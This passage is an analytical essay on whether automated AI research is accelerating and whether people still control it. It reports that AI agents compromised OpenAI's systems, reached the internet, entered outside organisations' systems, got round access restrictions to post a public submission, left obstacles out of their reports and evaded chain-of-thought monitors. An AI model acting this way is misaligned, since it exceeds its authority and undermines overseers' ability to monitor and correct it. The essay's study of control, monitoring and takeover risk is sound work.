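| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess), with the same weight | 1.5% | 0.10 |

Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026) reached a similar conclusion. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away, even if self-improvement were fully autonomous. If he measures strength in a comparable way, his range matches the bottom two rows almost exactly. He still expects very rapid progress compared with nearly any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

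These figures are less reassuring than they look, partly because they are averages over 16 points, and the later points probably helped much more than the early ones. Suppose the first ten points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the last six brought them to 4 times. Each of the last six would then have added about 18%, which exceeds the 15% threshold if all of that gain counts as research. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is rising. They conclude that the loop wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seemed to be strengthening.

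The return to research is the other weak point. A tenfold yearly gain in software, the highest published estimate, would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7% per point, and the 9% figure would exceed it. Some evidence favors the threefold estimate, though. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. Combined with threefold software gains, that should raise the best index score by about 17 points a year, close to the 16 or 17 that Epoch recorded between May 2024 and November 2025. Tenfold gains should have raised it by about 25 points a year.

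In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The note is dated 15 September 2026. METR later published its finding that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast, which would be an obvious reason to redo the calculation, but its list of research notes up to 16 November shows no revision.

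The analysis so far leaves out money. Better models bring in revenue, which labs spend on chips to train still better models. Lab revenue has grown about threefold a year, or roughly 7% for each index point. If better models caused all of that growth and spending on training compute kept pace with revenue, this second loop would add about 0.4 to the strengths in the table. That is more than the research loop contributes in three of the four rows. The true figure is lower, because some customers would have come anyway and labs still fund most of their spending with investors' money. Cunningham and colleagues expect loops of this kind to be slower, because data centres take time to build.

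### Millions of copies

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) presents a much more alarming view. Its authors include deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

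They note that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. Because AI systems can be copied and run in parallel, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, and this workforce would grow as it built better successors. They say preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks, and compress years of progress into months or less. InfoCom, citing Axios, reports that they also warned of hardware limits, incomplete automation and diminishing returns, which could slow or prevent this speed-up.

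Much of the apparent conflict with Naam and the calibration above comes from what each side means by an explosion. A lab could make years of progress in months without a self-sustaining loop. With fixed experiment compute, the effective *a* is 0.44 and progress fades. If full automation multiplied the research workforce by 1,000 overnight, the growth rate would jump about 21-fold (1,000^0.44), and the next doubling would take 17 days instead of a year. Each later doubling would take about 12% longer than the last, but the lab would still get through 11 doublings in the first year.

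That calculation almost certainly overstates the jump, because it applies a rough formula far outside the range anyone has observed. A thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips would mostly wait for results. The lab would also need enough chips to run all the agents, and a gradual handover would spread the jump over years. But even a much smaller jump could matter a lot. If the growth rate rose fivefold and then faded, the lab would still make about four years of progress in the first year. The eventual fading would therefore do little to help a government that has to respond within months.

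The two views differ more on what happens afterwards. If the jump fades, rivals and regulators have time to catch up, but if *a* exceeds *b*, the lead keeps widening. The authors warn that one company's or state's small advantage could then become decisive. They also fear that people would lose oversight of the research, and that new dangers, such as AI-assisted pandemics, would arrive faster than society could prepare.

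### Testing for a rising rate

Showing that a loop feeds itself requires a rate of progress that rises across successive generations of models. A high rate alone isn't enough. A lab might train three generations and measure how fast each one improves on the last, as a multiple of the lab's old pace. Results of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.9 would point to a single step up. A self-feeding loop would produce results like 1.9, 2.3 and 2.8, while 1.9, 1.6 and 1.3 would suggest a one-off gain that is wearing off.

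Even a pace that rises and then holds steady would be evidence of some feedback, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose *a* equals *b*, growth in staff and chips triples a lab's research input each year, and its software used to improve threefold a year. To sustain a ninefold yearly improvement in software, research input must also grow ninefold a year, so AI must supply an extra threefold increase every year. If AI instead tripled researchers' productivity once and never improved again, the pace would jump and then slowly fall back.

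The estimates appear to be rising. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and six weeks later METR estimated 1.9, with the 1.7 from the Haiku 5.5 card in between. If a long-run average rises when newer models are added, the newest ones have probably improved faster than the average. But METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 contains all three figures, and they didn't come from one consistent method. We would expect roughly this pattern early in a loop that feeds itself, but it could easily appear after a single step too.

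More generations will help, but perhaps slowly. With *a* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.6, the rate rises by only 15% with each doubling of the software, so it could take several doublings to distinguish the rise from measurement error. Any test also has to allow for changes in how fast staff and chips are growing, and for the temporary acceleration from handing over more of the work.

Labs could get an answer sooner from their own records. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The GovAI paper recommends that governments make labs report a similar list. The most useful missing number is how much research each further gain in capability adds. METR's pilot comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 shows how one might measure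 it. The 1.8-fold gain it found would clear the 15% bar only if the two models were less than four index points apart, even before accounting for the chips that research also needs.

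## What could hold the loop back

A feedback loop slows down when the research needs something that better models can't supply. METR looked for such bottlenecks at Anthropic in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data. In the findings thezvi quotes, METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months.

METR isn't confident in this assessment, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell what changed METR's mind or in which direction. The finding is also narrower than it sounds, because a chip shortage that held Anthropic to double its old pace would still allow further progress. METR separately says that the lack of observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns creates a significant risk of even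 faster acceleration, though it admits it may have missed something important. Its four areas also leave out the time a training run takes, and don't separately cover choosing what to try or checking results.

### Experiment compute

If a lab is short of experiment compute, its records should show jobs waiting longer for chips and a growing backlog of untested ideas. The researcher who told METR that code was no longer a bottleneck said the remaining bottlenecks were ideas and compute. According to Barlark, another researcher credited "claudification" with letting staff try many more experiments at once, which also increases demand for chips.

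These remarks are compatible with METR's finding. Some input is always the scarcest, and once coding takes little time, researchers notice the next one. Compute could hold the loop back if Anthropic can't get more of it as fast as its researchers can use it.

A lab can buy more chips, divert some from serving customers, or get more out of the ones it has. The records METR saw included improvements in compute utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical capacity that goes into useful calculation. If a lab raised that share from 30% to 45%, it could run 50% more experiments on the same chips, though the share can't exceed 100%. Researchers can also test ideas on smaller models or stop unpromising runs early, but both can mislead them about what works at full size. Anthropic has proposed that labs publish how they allocate their computing power, which would help outsiders see whether experiments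 are losing computing power to other uses.

### Training compute and the supply of chips

Training compute hasn't stopped Anthropic's progress, but it makes doubling the pace harder. Cotra treats a model's overall capability as the product of software efficiency and training compute. Suppose each used to contribute half of a lab's progress. For overall progress to double, software would have to improve three times as fast if training compute kept growing at its old rate, and four times as fast if it stopped growing.

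Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times. After allowing for experiment compute and for ideas getting harder to find, she concludes that researchers may need about a 10-fold uplift to double overall progress. Greenblatt's formula gives only 3.5 when applied directly to overall progress, because that ignores the part that comes from bigger training runs. Cotra calls her 10-fold figure very uncertain. But if it's roughly right, either the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported is less exaggerated than it seems, or other causes, such as extra experiment compute, produced much of the speedup.

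A chip shortage would show up in a lab's records as final training runs that start late or are smaller than planned. Money doesn't look like the main constraint. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But revenue grows faster than data centres can be built, and serving the customers who bring it in takes chips that could otherwise train models.

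Labs get around a shortage of computing mainly by finding methods that produce a better model from a training run of the same size. Moving more computing into reinforcement learning has also helped, though *METR Time Horizons* expected progress to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR had found no such slowdown at Anthropic by October 2026. That counts somewhat against the forecast, but the forecast extends through 2027, and Anthropic may have started expanding reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

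### Data and training environments

Pretraining needs text, and reinforcement learning needs environments, which are practice tasks with a way to score the attempts. If either ran short, a lab would see smaller gains from each new batch, or need more hours of expert work to build each useful environment. METR saw Anthropic's figures on data efficiency (how much a model learns from a given amount of data) and found no significant bottleneck, including in data. This is reassuring about the total supply but doesn't show which skills the data can teach.

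Labs already use models to write synthetic text and practice tasks, so the harder part is scoring the answers. An agent can write a coding exercise along with tests that check whether a solution works, but it can't write an equally good test of whether a research plan was wise, because the outcome may take months to emerge and depend on many other decisions. Any shortage of training environments is therefore likely to appear first in open-ended work, while models continue to improve at coding and mathematics.

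### Harder ideas and the choice of what to try

To measure diminishing returns, a lab could record how many hours and how much compute each further 1% gain in efficiency takes. The NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest in which METR tested agents, provides a small record of this kind. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contributors have cut the training time in 82 steps since May 2024, from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people spent roughly 16 hours on each 1% gain.

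METR then gave six AI models the contest code as it stood in March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. The two best were GPT-5.5, which made the code only about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster. METR estimates that people would have achieved the larger gain for about $3,750. But people had already been optimising this code for almost two years. Contestants also can't change the task, whereas a lab whose pretraining ideas are running out can move its staff to reinforcement learning or data. That may be why METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic as a whole.

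thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has since shared how the perplexity of its pretraining has improved over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. To show diminishing returns, one would have to compare these improvements with the research effort and computing power behind each of them.

The most active contributors to the speedrun told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. A researcher with better judgement about what to try would save far more time than one who only coded faster. Anthropic's staff seem to have partly made up for the limits of their judgement by giving Claude ten ideas at once. Suppose a researcher used to test 10 ideas a month, of which one worked. With AI she tests 50 but chooses less carefully, so only one in 20 works. She now makes 2.5 discoveries a month instead of one, but each takes 20 experiments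 instead of 10 and so uses more chips.

A lab can detect this by comparing the number of experiments it runs with the number of changes it adopts. The speedrun's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the agents' proposals could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original. Agents are therefore useful for finding small improvements, but the estimate is little evidence of whether they can find a new line of research.

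### Checking results

In the same test, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress until careful verification showed that their gains were random noise. Training runs that use the same method can give slightly different results, so confirming a small improvement takes many runs. Suppose results typically vary by 1% from run to run. To confirm a 1% gain with reasonable confidence (a difference of three standard errors), a lab needs about 18 runs of each version, and to confirm a 0.5% gain it needs about 72. Smaller improvements therefore take much more compute to check, which leaves fewer chips for testing new ideas.

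Limited human attention could also hold the loop back. Anthropic already describes code review as a bottleneck, and the agents that worked on unpublished conference papers presented weak results as real findings. If a lab couldn't check work fast enough, finished work would wait longer for review. If the lab responded by checking less, it would later have to reverse more of the changes it had accepted.

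Labs use AI reviewers and automatic tests to check work faster, which works best where correctness is exact. According to thezvi, Claude and Levent Alpoge recently proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The original proof was 17.4 million lines long, too long for anyone to review by hand, but it was written in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. AI research has no equivalent of Lean for checking whether a new training method will still help at full size, so someone has to do the large run to find out.

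### The time a training run takes

A full training run takes weeks or months, which limits how often a new model can help build the next one. If each generation takes three months, the loop runs four times a year, however quickly agents work. This limits yearly progress only indirectly, because a lab can put more improvements into each run. In the sequence that 80,000 Hours imagines, two years of progress eventually fit into six weeks. At that rate, a three-month generation would have to deliver about four years of progress, unless the lab made generations much shorter.

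The relevant records are the dates when each training run started and finished, and when staff could use the resulting model. Anthropic finished three models between July and October 2026, so its rounds may already be short, but those finish dates don't show whether the runs overlapped or whether each model helped build the next. A lab can shorten the wait for a new model by putting more chips on a run, starting the next run before the last has finished, or training an existing network further instead of starting again. Each method works only up to a point, and the first two require more chips at once.

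### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects such frictions to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in March, Lambert (2026) accepts that models will become central to AI development and predicts at least a year of rapid progress. But he argues that an intelligence explosion requires a closed loop, in which models keep improving themselves without losing efficiency and each round brings bigger gains than the last.

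Lambert is right that the loop is still open. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish cites METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But he adds that METR thinks the pace could accelerate further by default. The open loop is less reassuring about speed than Lambert suggests, because research can speed up a great deal while people still do the most important parts.

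His doubt about bigger gains has held up less well. Mythos appeared about two weeks after his essay, and METR later found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. That may have been a one-time increase, which would fit a weaker version of his prediction.

Lambert also expects more loss and repetition as labs use more agents and computing power. The speedrun supports him, since the agents' progress levelled off well before they had used up their budgets. However, the feedback model already allows for duplicated work, and a loop can lose a lot of effort and still accelerate, so losses alone don't show that self-improvement is linear.

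He borrows another argument, the "complexity brake", from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who held that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Allen pointed out that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This seems like weak evidence about AI. Technology continued to advance after 1900 despite the decline, partly because many more people were doing research. Labs can now add agents much faster than countries could add scientists. The brake may well exist, but METR saw no sign that it was slowing Anthropic much in 2026.

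Lambert's strongest argument is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. He discusses Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a tool that lets agents run experiments to lower a model's test loss (its prediction error on text it hasn't seen). A lower loss doesn't necessarily make a model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and Lambert thinks over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, particularly without damaging the model's other abilities. Anthropic's gains across many benchmarks show that the lab as a whole can do this, but it is much less clear whether agents can. McCandlish's remark suggests that people still do much of this work.

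Lambert also predicts that models will reach a ceiling on research, as they have on writing, because there are too many things to try and the goal is too vague. He has been right about writing so far, at least according to thezvi, who still called AI remarkably bad at it in late November. The Riemann proof fits Lambert's argument less well, because the number of possible proofs is enormous. But a proof has an exact goal, so vague goals look like a bigger obstacle than the number of options.

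### What the "self" is

Salvaggio compares a closed self-improvement loop to a microphone picking up its own speaker. Agents running on one model share the same training, so they tend to converge on the same tasks, and he argues that recursive improvement needs more varied input. He quotes a technical paper's claim that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". A test suite can be that signal for code, but nobody has built a comparably good one for choosing between two research programmes.

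This makes his question about the "self" practical. If the self is a model working alone, it lacks a reliable signal for much of the research. If the self is the whole lab, staff can supply judgement where automatic scoring fails, so the objection applies much more to fully autonomous research than to what labs do now. The microphone comparison also leaves out the experiments. A training run can give the model new information by contradicting its prediction. The agents could still waste much of their effort by choosing the same experiments. A lab could gauge this problem by counting duplicate proposals and checking whether another company's model proposes different ones.

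### From gradable tasks to open-ended research

Most of these bottlenecks would matter less if skills learned on gradable tasks carried over to open-ended research. The proofs are the best evidence that training on solved problems can produce abilities that go well beyond those problems. 80,000 Hours also reports that researchers at Anthropic see early signs of Claude doing major research by itself in several parts of the training process. But proofs are gradable, so they don't show that the skills carry over to open-ended research, and the early signs were described in interviews, not measured.

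Naam finds that task lengths projected from benchmarks are 33 times those of real internal tasks at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. If task lengths grow tenfold a year, as they recently did on METR's benchmark, a constant 33-fold gap would only delay automation by about 18 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. A lab could check this by repeating the same set of messy tasks with each new model.

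Some of the skill seems likely to carry over, though much less to research judgement than to coding. That is enough to speed up a lab whose staff supply the judgement, but not for the much faster loop in which millions of agents work without staff.

### How forecasters moved

METR's report changed some prominent forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours, Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, said he had been seriously wrong and called the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. His old range fits his earlier guess that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.55 times as productive, which his formula converts to a speed-up of 1.27 times with no extra experiment compute. If METR is right, he probably underestimated the uplift, the growth in experiment compute, or both. His new forecast can come true only if neither limited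 compute nor the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas stops the uplift from growing.

Buck Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year, and thinks AI would then probably take over. A year is too short to plan and build many new data centres, so this scenario depends on software improving very quickly on chips that labs already have or will soon receive. The short timeline also leaves little time for slow training runs or careful checking.

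Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year assumes that the acceleration compounds, so each new model has to speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Salvaggio quotes, said that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "a couple of months away". He also expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. The first forecast assumes that choosing what to try will very soon stop being a bottleneck.

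Thezvi made only minor updates, because he had already expected fast progress and few bottlenecks. Naam didn't change his view, because he thinks messy real-world work limits agents much more than benchmarks suggest. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. If they're right, the pace of progress depends heavily on how long labs can keep increasing their spending.

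In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger gives a different reason not to update on Anthropic's speed-up. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, so they might be getting the same gain from reinforcement learning later. On this view, Anthropic removed one bottleneck by adopting a method that already worked elsewhere, and its pace should level off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, which counts slightly against this explanation, but Anthropic may have taken longer to use the method at large scale.

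OpenAI is a good test of this explanation because it gained from reasoning models early and now also uses coding agents heavily. If agents doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI's models should start improving faster a second time. So far, nostalgebraist sees only one such change at each company.

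## Checking whether people still direct the work

According to The Indian Express, METR concluded that human researchers remain in control of the work at Anthropic. OpenAI describes its own research in much the same way. "In control" is hard to check, but a lab could document narrower facts: who chooses the research goals, who approves a training run, how much of the AI's work a person understands before it takes effect, whether the lab can stop and ever has, and whether there is time to test one model before it helps build the next.

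### Who specifies the tasks

Dean Ball's argument in Hyperdimensional is mostly about who chooses the goals. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast on "well-specified tasks", and Ball asks who specifies those tasks. He suspects that human researchers usually do, guided by objectives that managers and executives set for the whole firm. In that case AI is doing work that people have defined, which he calls weak recursion and considers historically normal.

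Ball calls it a bad idea to let AI run the development of its successors with little practical oversight, and he supports laws and norms to keep people in control "not just in name but in actual fact". But he considers this risk relatively narrow. For the wider dangers of faster progress, he favours placing outside evaluators in the labs, disclosing worrying incidents and auditing safety practices. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI.

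But he seems to have misread METR's phrase. "Well-specified" describes the tasks used to test the models. Benchmark writers specified them, and the tasks would have been just as well specified even if Claude had planned all of Anthropic's research by itself.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more direct evidence. The company sorted its agents' output into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of research activity in August 2026 than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what they wrote. This supports Ball, although planning takes few words whoever does it, since one sentence may be enough to drop a project that would have needed thousands of lines of code.

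A lab could get stronger evidence by tracing, for each major change in its latest model, who first proposed the idea, who compared it with the alternatives, and whether people chose what the agents recommended. If agents supply every option and analysis, the person choosing still formally sets the direction but has much less influence over it.

### How supervision can become nominal

Ball's evidence describes the present, whereas people who fear the loop mostly worry about how the arrangement will change. His employer, OpenAI, shares some of that worry. It has said that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", but that people may struggle to monitor or direct research as AI does more of it, and could lose practical control, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* includes the goal of "finding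 ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop", which is a lower bar than having people direct it.

People could lose practical control without deciding to hand it over. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. Before June, its agents had run for less total time than its people worked. Suppose a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day checking agents. Each hour of checking then has to cover about six hours of agent work, or about 25 if the agents' work quadruples. She might read every change at first, later read only the agents' summaries, and finally look only at what an automated reviewer flags. Each step would seem reasonable because the agents' earlier work had mostly been fine. She would still be approving every change, but most of them without looking at them.

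Approval records alone aren't enough to detect this kind of drift. If reviewers used to reject 20% of agents' changes and now reject 2%, the agents may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading. A lab could tell the difference by planting known faults among the changes and counting how many the reviewers catch. It could also pick merged changes at random and ask the person who approved each one to explain it without help from AI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published such figures, so outsiders, and possibly the labs themselves, don't know what share of AI-made changes people understand.

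Relying on summaries is also risky because they can be incomplete or misleading. In a system card passage quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. The company also describes how a model could corrupt research that later decisions rely on, for example by altering results, generating unsuitable training data or giving researchers a misleading account of an experiment. People choose the next task partly on the basis of reports about the last one, so an agent that writes the reports can influence the choice. This makes it less useful to ask who specifies the tasks.

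### Who approves a training run

In late September 2026 OpenAI proposed that labs should document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, ideally in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. Each claim must rest on stated evidence, which a sceptical reviewer can then challenge. For instance, the claim that a model can't reach the internet might rest on a list of every outside connection and a record of attempts to break out through each one.

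OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". The company doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in complex new ways at each level of capability. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that, under the proposal, several senior people would review each case, including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them could veto the training run. The leaders responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

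The proposal most relevant to a feedback loop is that labs should be able to trace everything a misaligned model has contributed to, such as training data it wrote or answers it scored. A lab that finds a serious fault in one model could then identify which later models might share it, check them, and remove the affected material.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside the company, which is where the model does research. OpenAI has since partly filled this gap. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board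 may oversee them.

All of these reviewers belong to OpenAI or its parent foundation. Their vetoes can still be useful, but outsiders would learn a lot from knowing how often the reviewers have used them and how many safety cases they have sent back for more work.

### Whether a lab can stop

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026. The first pause followed a July incident involving several models that were running with reduced safeguards during cybersecurity tests. By OpenAI's account, the models communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems. The systems belonged to the AI company Hugging Face and four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

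OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Early signs that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities made the response more urgent. Staff checked each type of work separately and restarted it only when it met stricter rules on isolation. In mid-August the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour.

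The second pause began in September, after a model in training contacted an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives 20 September, which fits much better with a pause that lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October.

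During those 11 days, OpenAI used agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of the few outside connections it had kept after July for purposes such as logging, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training without giving the models live internet access. It says the block will stay until it has adequate safeguards.

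Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei has called for the industry to slow down, delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will give up time voluntarily, but it is weaker evidence that the company can halt work already under way.

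These decisions are evidence for Ball's side. People stopped valuable work, and OpenAI says doing so put it at a competitive disadvantage. But OpenAI itself set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. It announced the October restart about three weeks after it happened. The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV.

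Research can also continue at much the same scale when a lab restricts one model. OpenAI restricted work on Astra on 7 August. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work it analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI suggests that researchers found other uses for the chips. Pausing one model may therefore make that model safer without slowing the feedback loop much, if the other models are also good at research.

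### Noticing that something is wrong

OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Deciding to give the order can take much longer. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the alert was among the most serious, staff then had up to 30 more minutes to show that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. An agent might therefore keep working for up to an hour after detection, and much longer if the monitors missed what it was doing.

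AI companies have missed a good deal of what their models did. Before the July incident, OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover all the training and testing in which models could use tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company has since reviewed its models' past activity and notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions by its agents. Business Standard adds that Anthropic has also disclosed cases in which its models attacked other organisations' systems or took unapproved actions on them. People at both companies could have stopped these agents, but for some time they didn't know what the agents were doing.

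In some cases, an agent went beyond what people had allowed in order to finish an assigned task. OpenAI describes an internal model that found an improvement for the NanoGPT speedrun contest. Staff had told it to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission, so the model got around the restrictions on outside access and submitted its work publicly. Earlier models had usually stopped and reported back when they met such a barrier, but this one often kept trying.

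This case complicates Ball's argument because a person had specified the task and the model still acted outside its authority. OpenAI later let staff use the model again on a limited basis. According to IT Brief New Zealand, it saw no serious attempts to get around the new controls in the first several weeks, and it relaxed some of those controls because they had interrupted work unnecessarily.

Better monitoring also slows the work. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitors used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity they checked. A lab short of chips could free some for research by monitoring less, so the share of model activity it monitors would be worth publishing.

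### Reading the models' reasoning

Much of this monitoring depends on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. If a model writes that it intends to cheat on a test, another model can read this and flag it. Actions alone are often ambiguous. Deleting a file, for example, may be sabotage or tidying up.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable. In a passage thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading it in some tests. He expects such monitoring to have little value soon where it matters most, but accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they see both the reasoning and the actions.

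Training can make the problem worse. If the program that scores a model's answers also penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing what it does. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore recommend hiding the reasoning from automated graders. They also call for tamper-proof records of agents' activity, which would help investigators reconstruct an incident.

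OpenAI has since proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with monitorability as the main criterion for passing the first limit. According to InfoCom, the company has found that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable. Its leaders also argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. On that view, alignment alone wouldn't be enough to keep people directing the work.

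### Time to test one model before the next

80,000 Hours worries about the shrinking time between new models. How soon this becomes a problem depends on how long safety tests take. Suppose proper tests take four weeks. If a lab produces a new model every 12 weeks, it can test each one and still have eight weeks to use it for research. If it produces one every six weeks, only two weeks remain. If it produces one every three weeks, the next model arrives before the last one's tests are finished, so the lab must test less, wait, or use models it hasn't fully tested.

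The clearest recent example is fairly encouraging because test results changed a commercially important decision, even with models arriving quickly. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. Internal tests had shown that it was more deceptive about what it had done and more inclined to press ahead without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't among the models involved in the September pause. It released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later (Bloomberg, 2026).

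But that decision was about public release, and a model can help with research before anyone outside the company sees it. A useful record would show when a model's safety tests finished and when it first worked on its successor. If the research regularly starts before the tests finish, they can't protect the next model, however carefully the company handles releases.

More time wouldn't help much if the models behaved differently when tested. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Thezvi infers that alignment may therefore have declined despite the similar scores. That's plausible, though a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour.

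Tom Davidson told Transformer in 2025 that it's most important to go slowly when the most extreme risks emerge. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now wants a longer pause than any lab has tried. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that he calls for a halt until alignment and security are in a much better state, and that he thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

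### Using the same speed-up for safety

Faster AI research would be less worrying if safety research sped up at least as much. Ball's case against a ban relies partly on AI's value for safety work. The strongest evidence that AI can do such research is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley.

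The researchers chose ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small open model. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model. The agents could read each other's results and continued until progress levelled off, for up to 48 hours.

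For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the agents achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which rewards balanced progress. Closing 80% of one gap and 20% of another gives a combined score of 40%, and failing to improve on even one benchmark gives a score of zero. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

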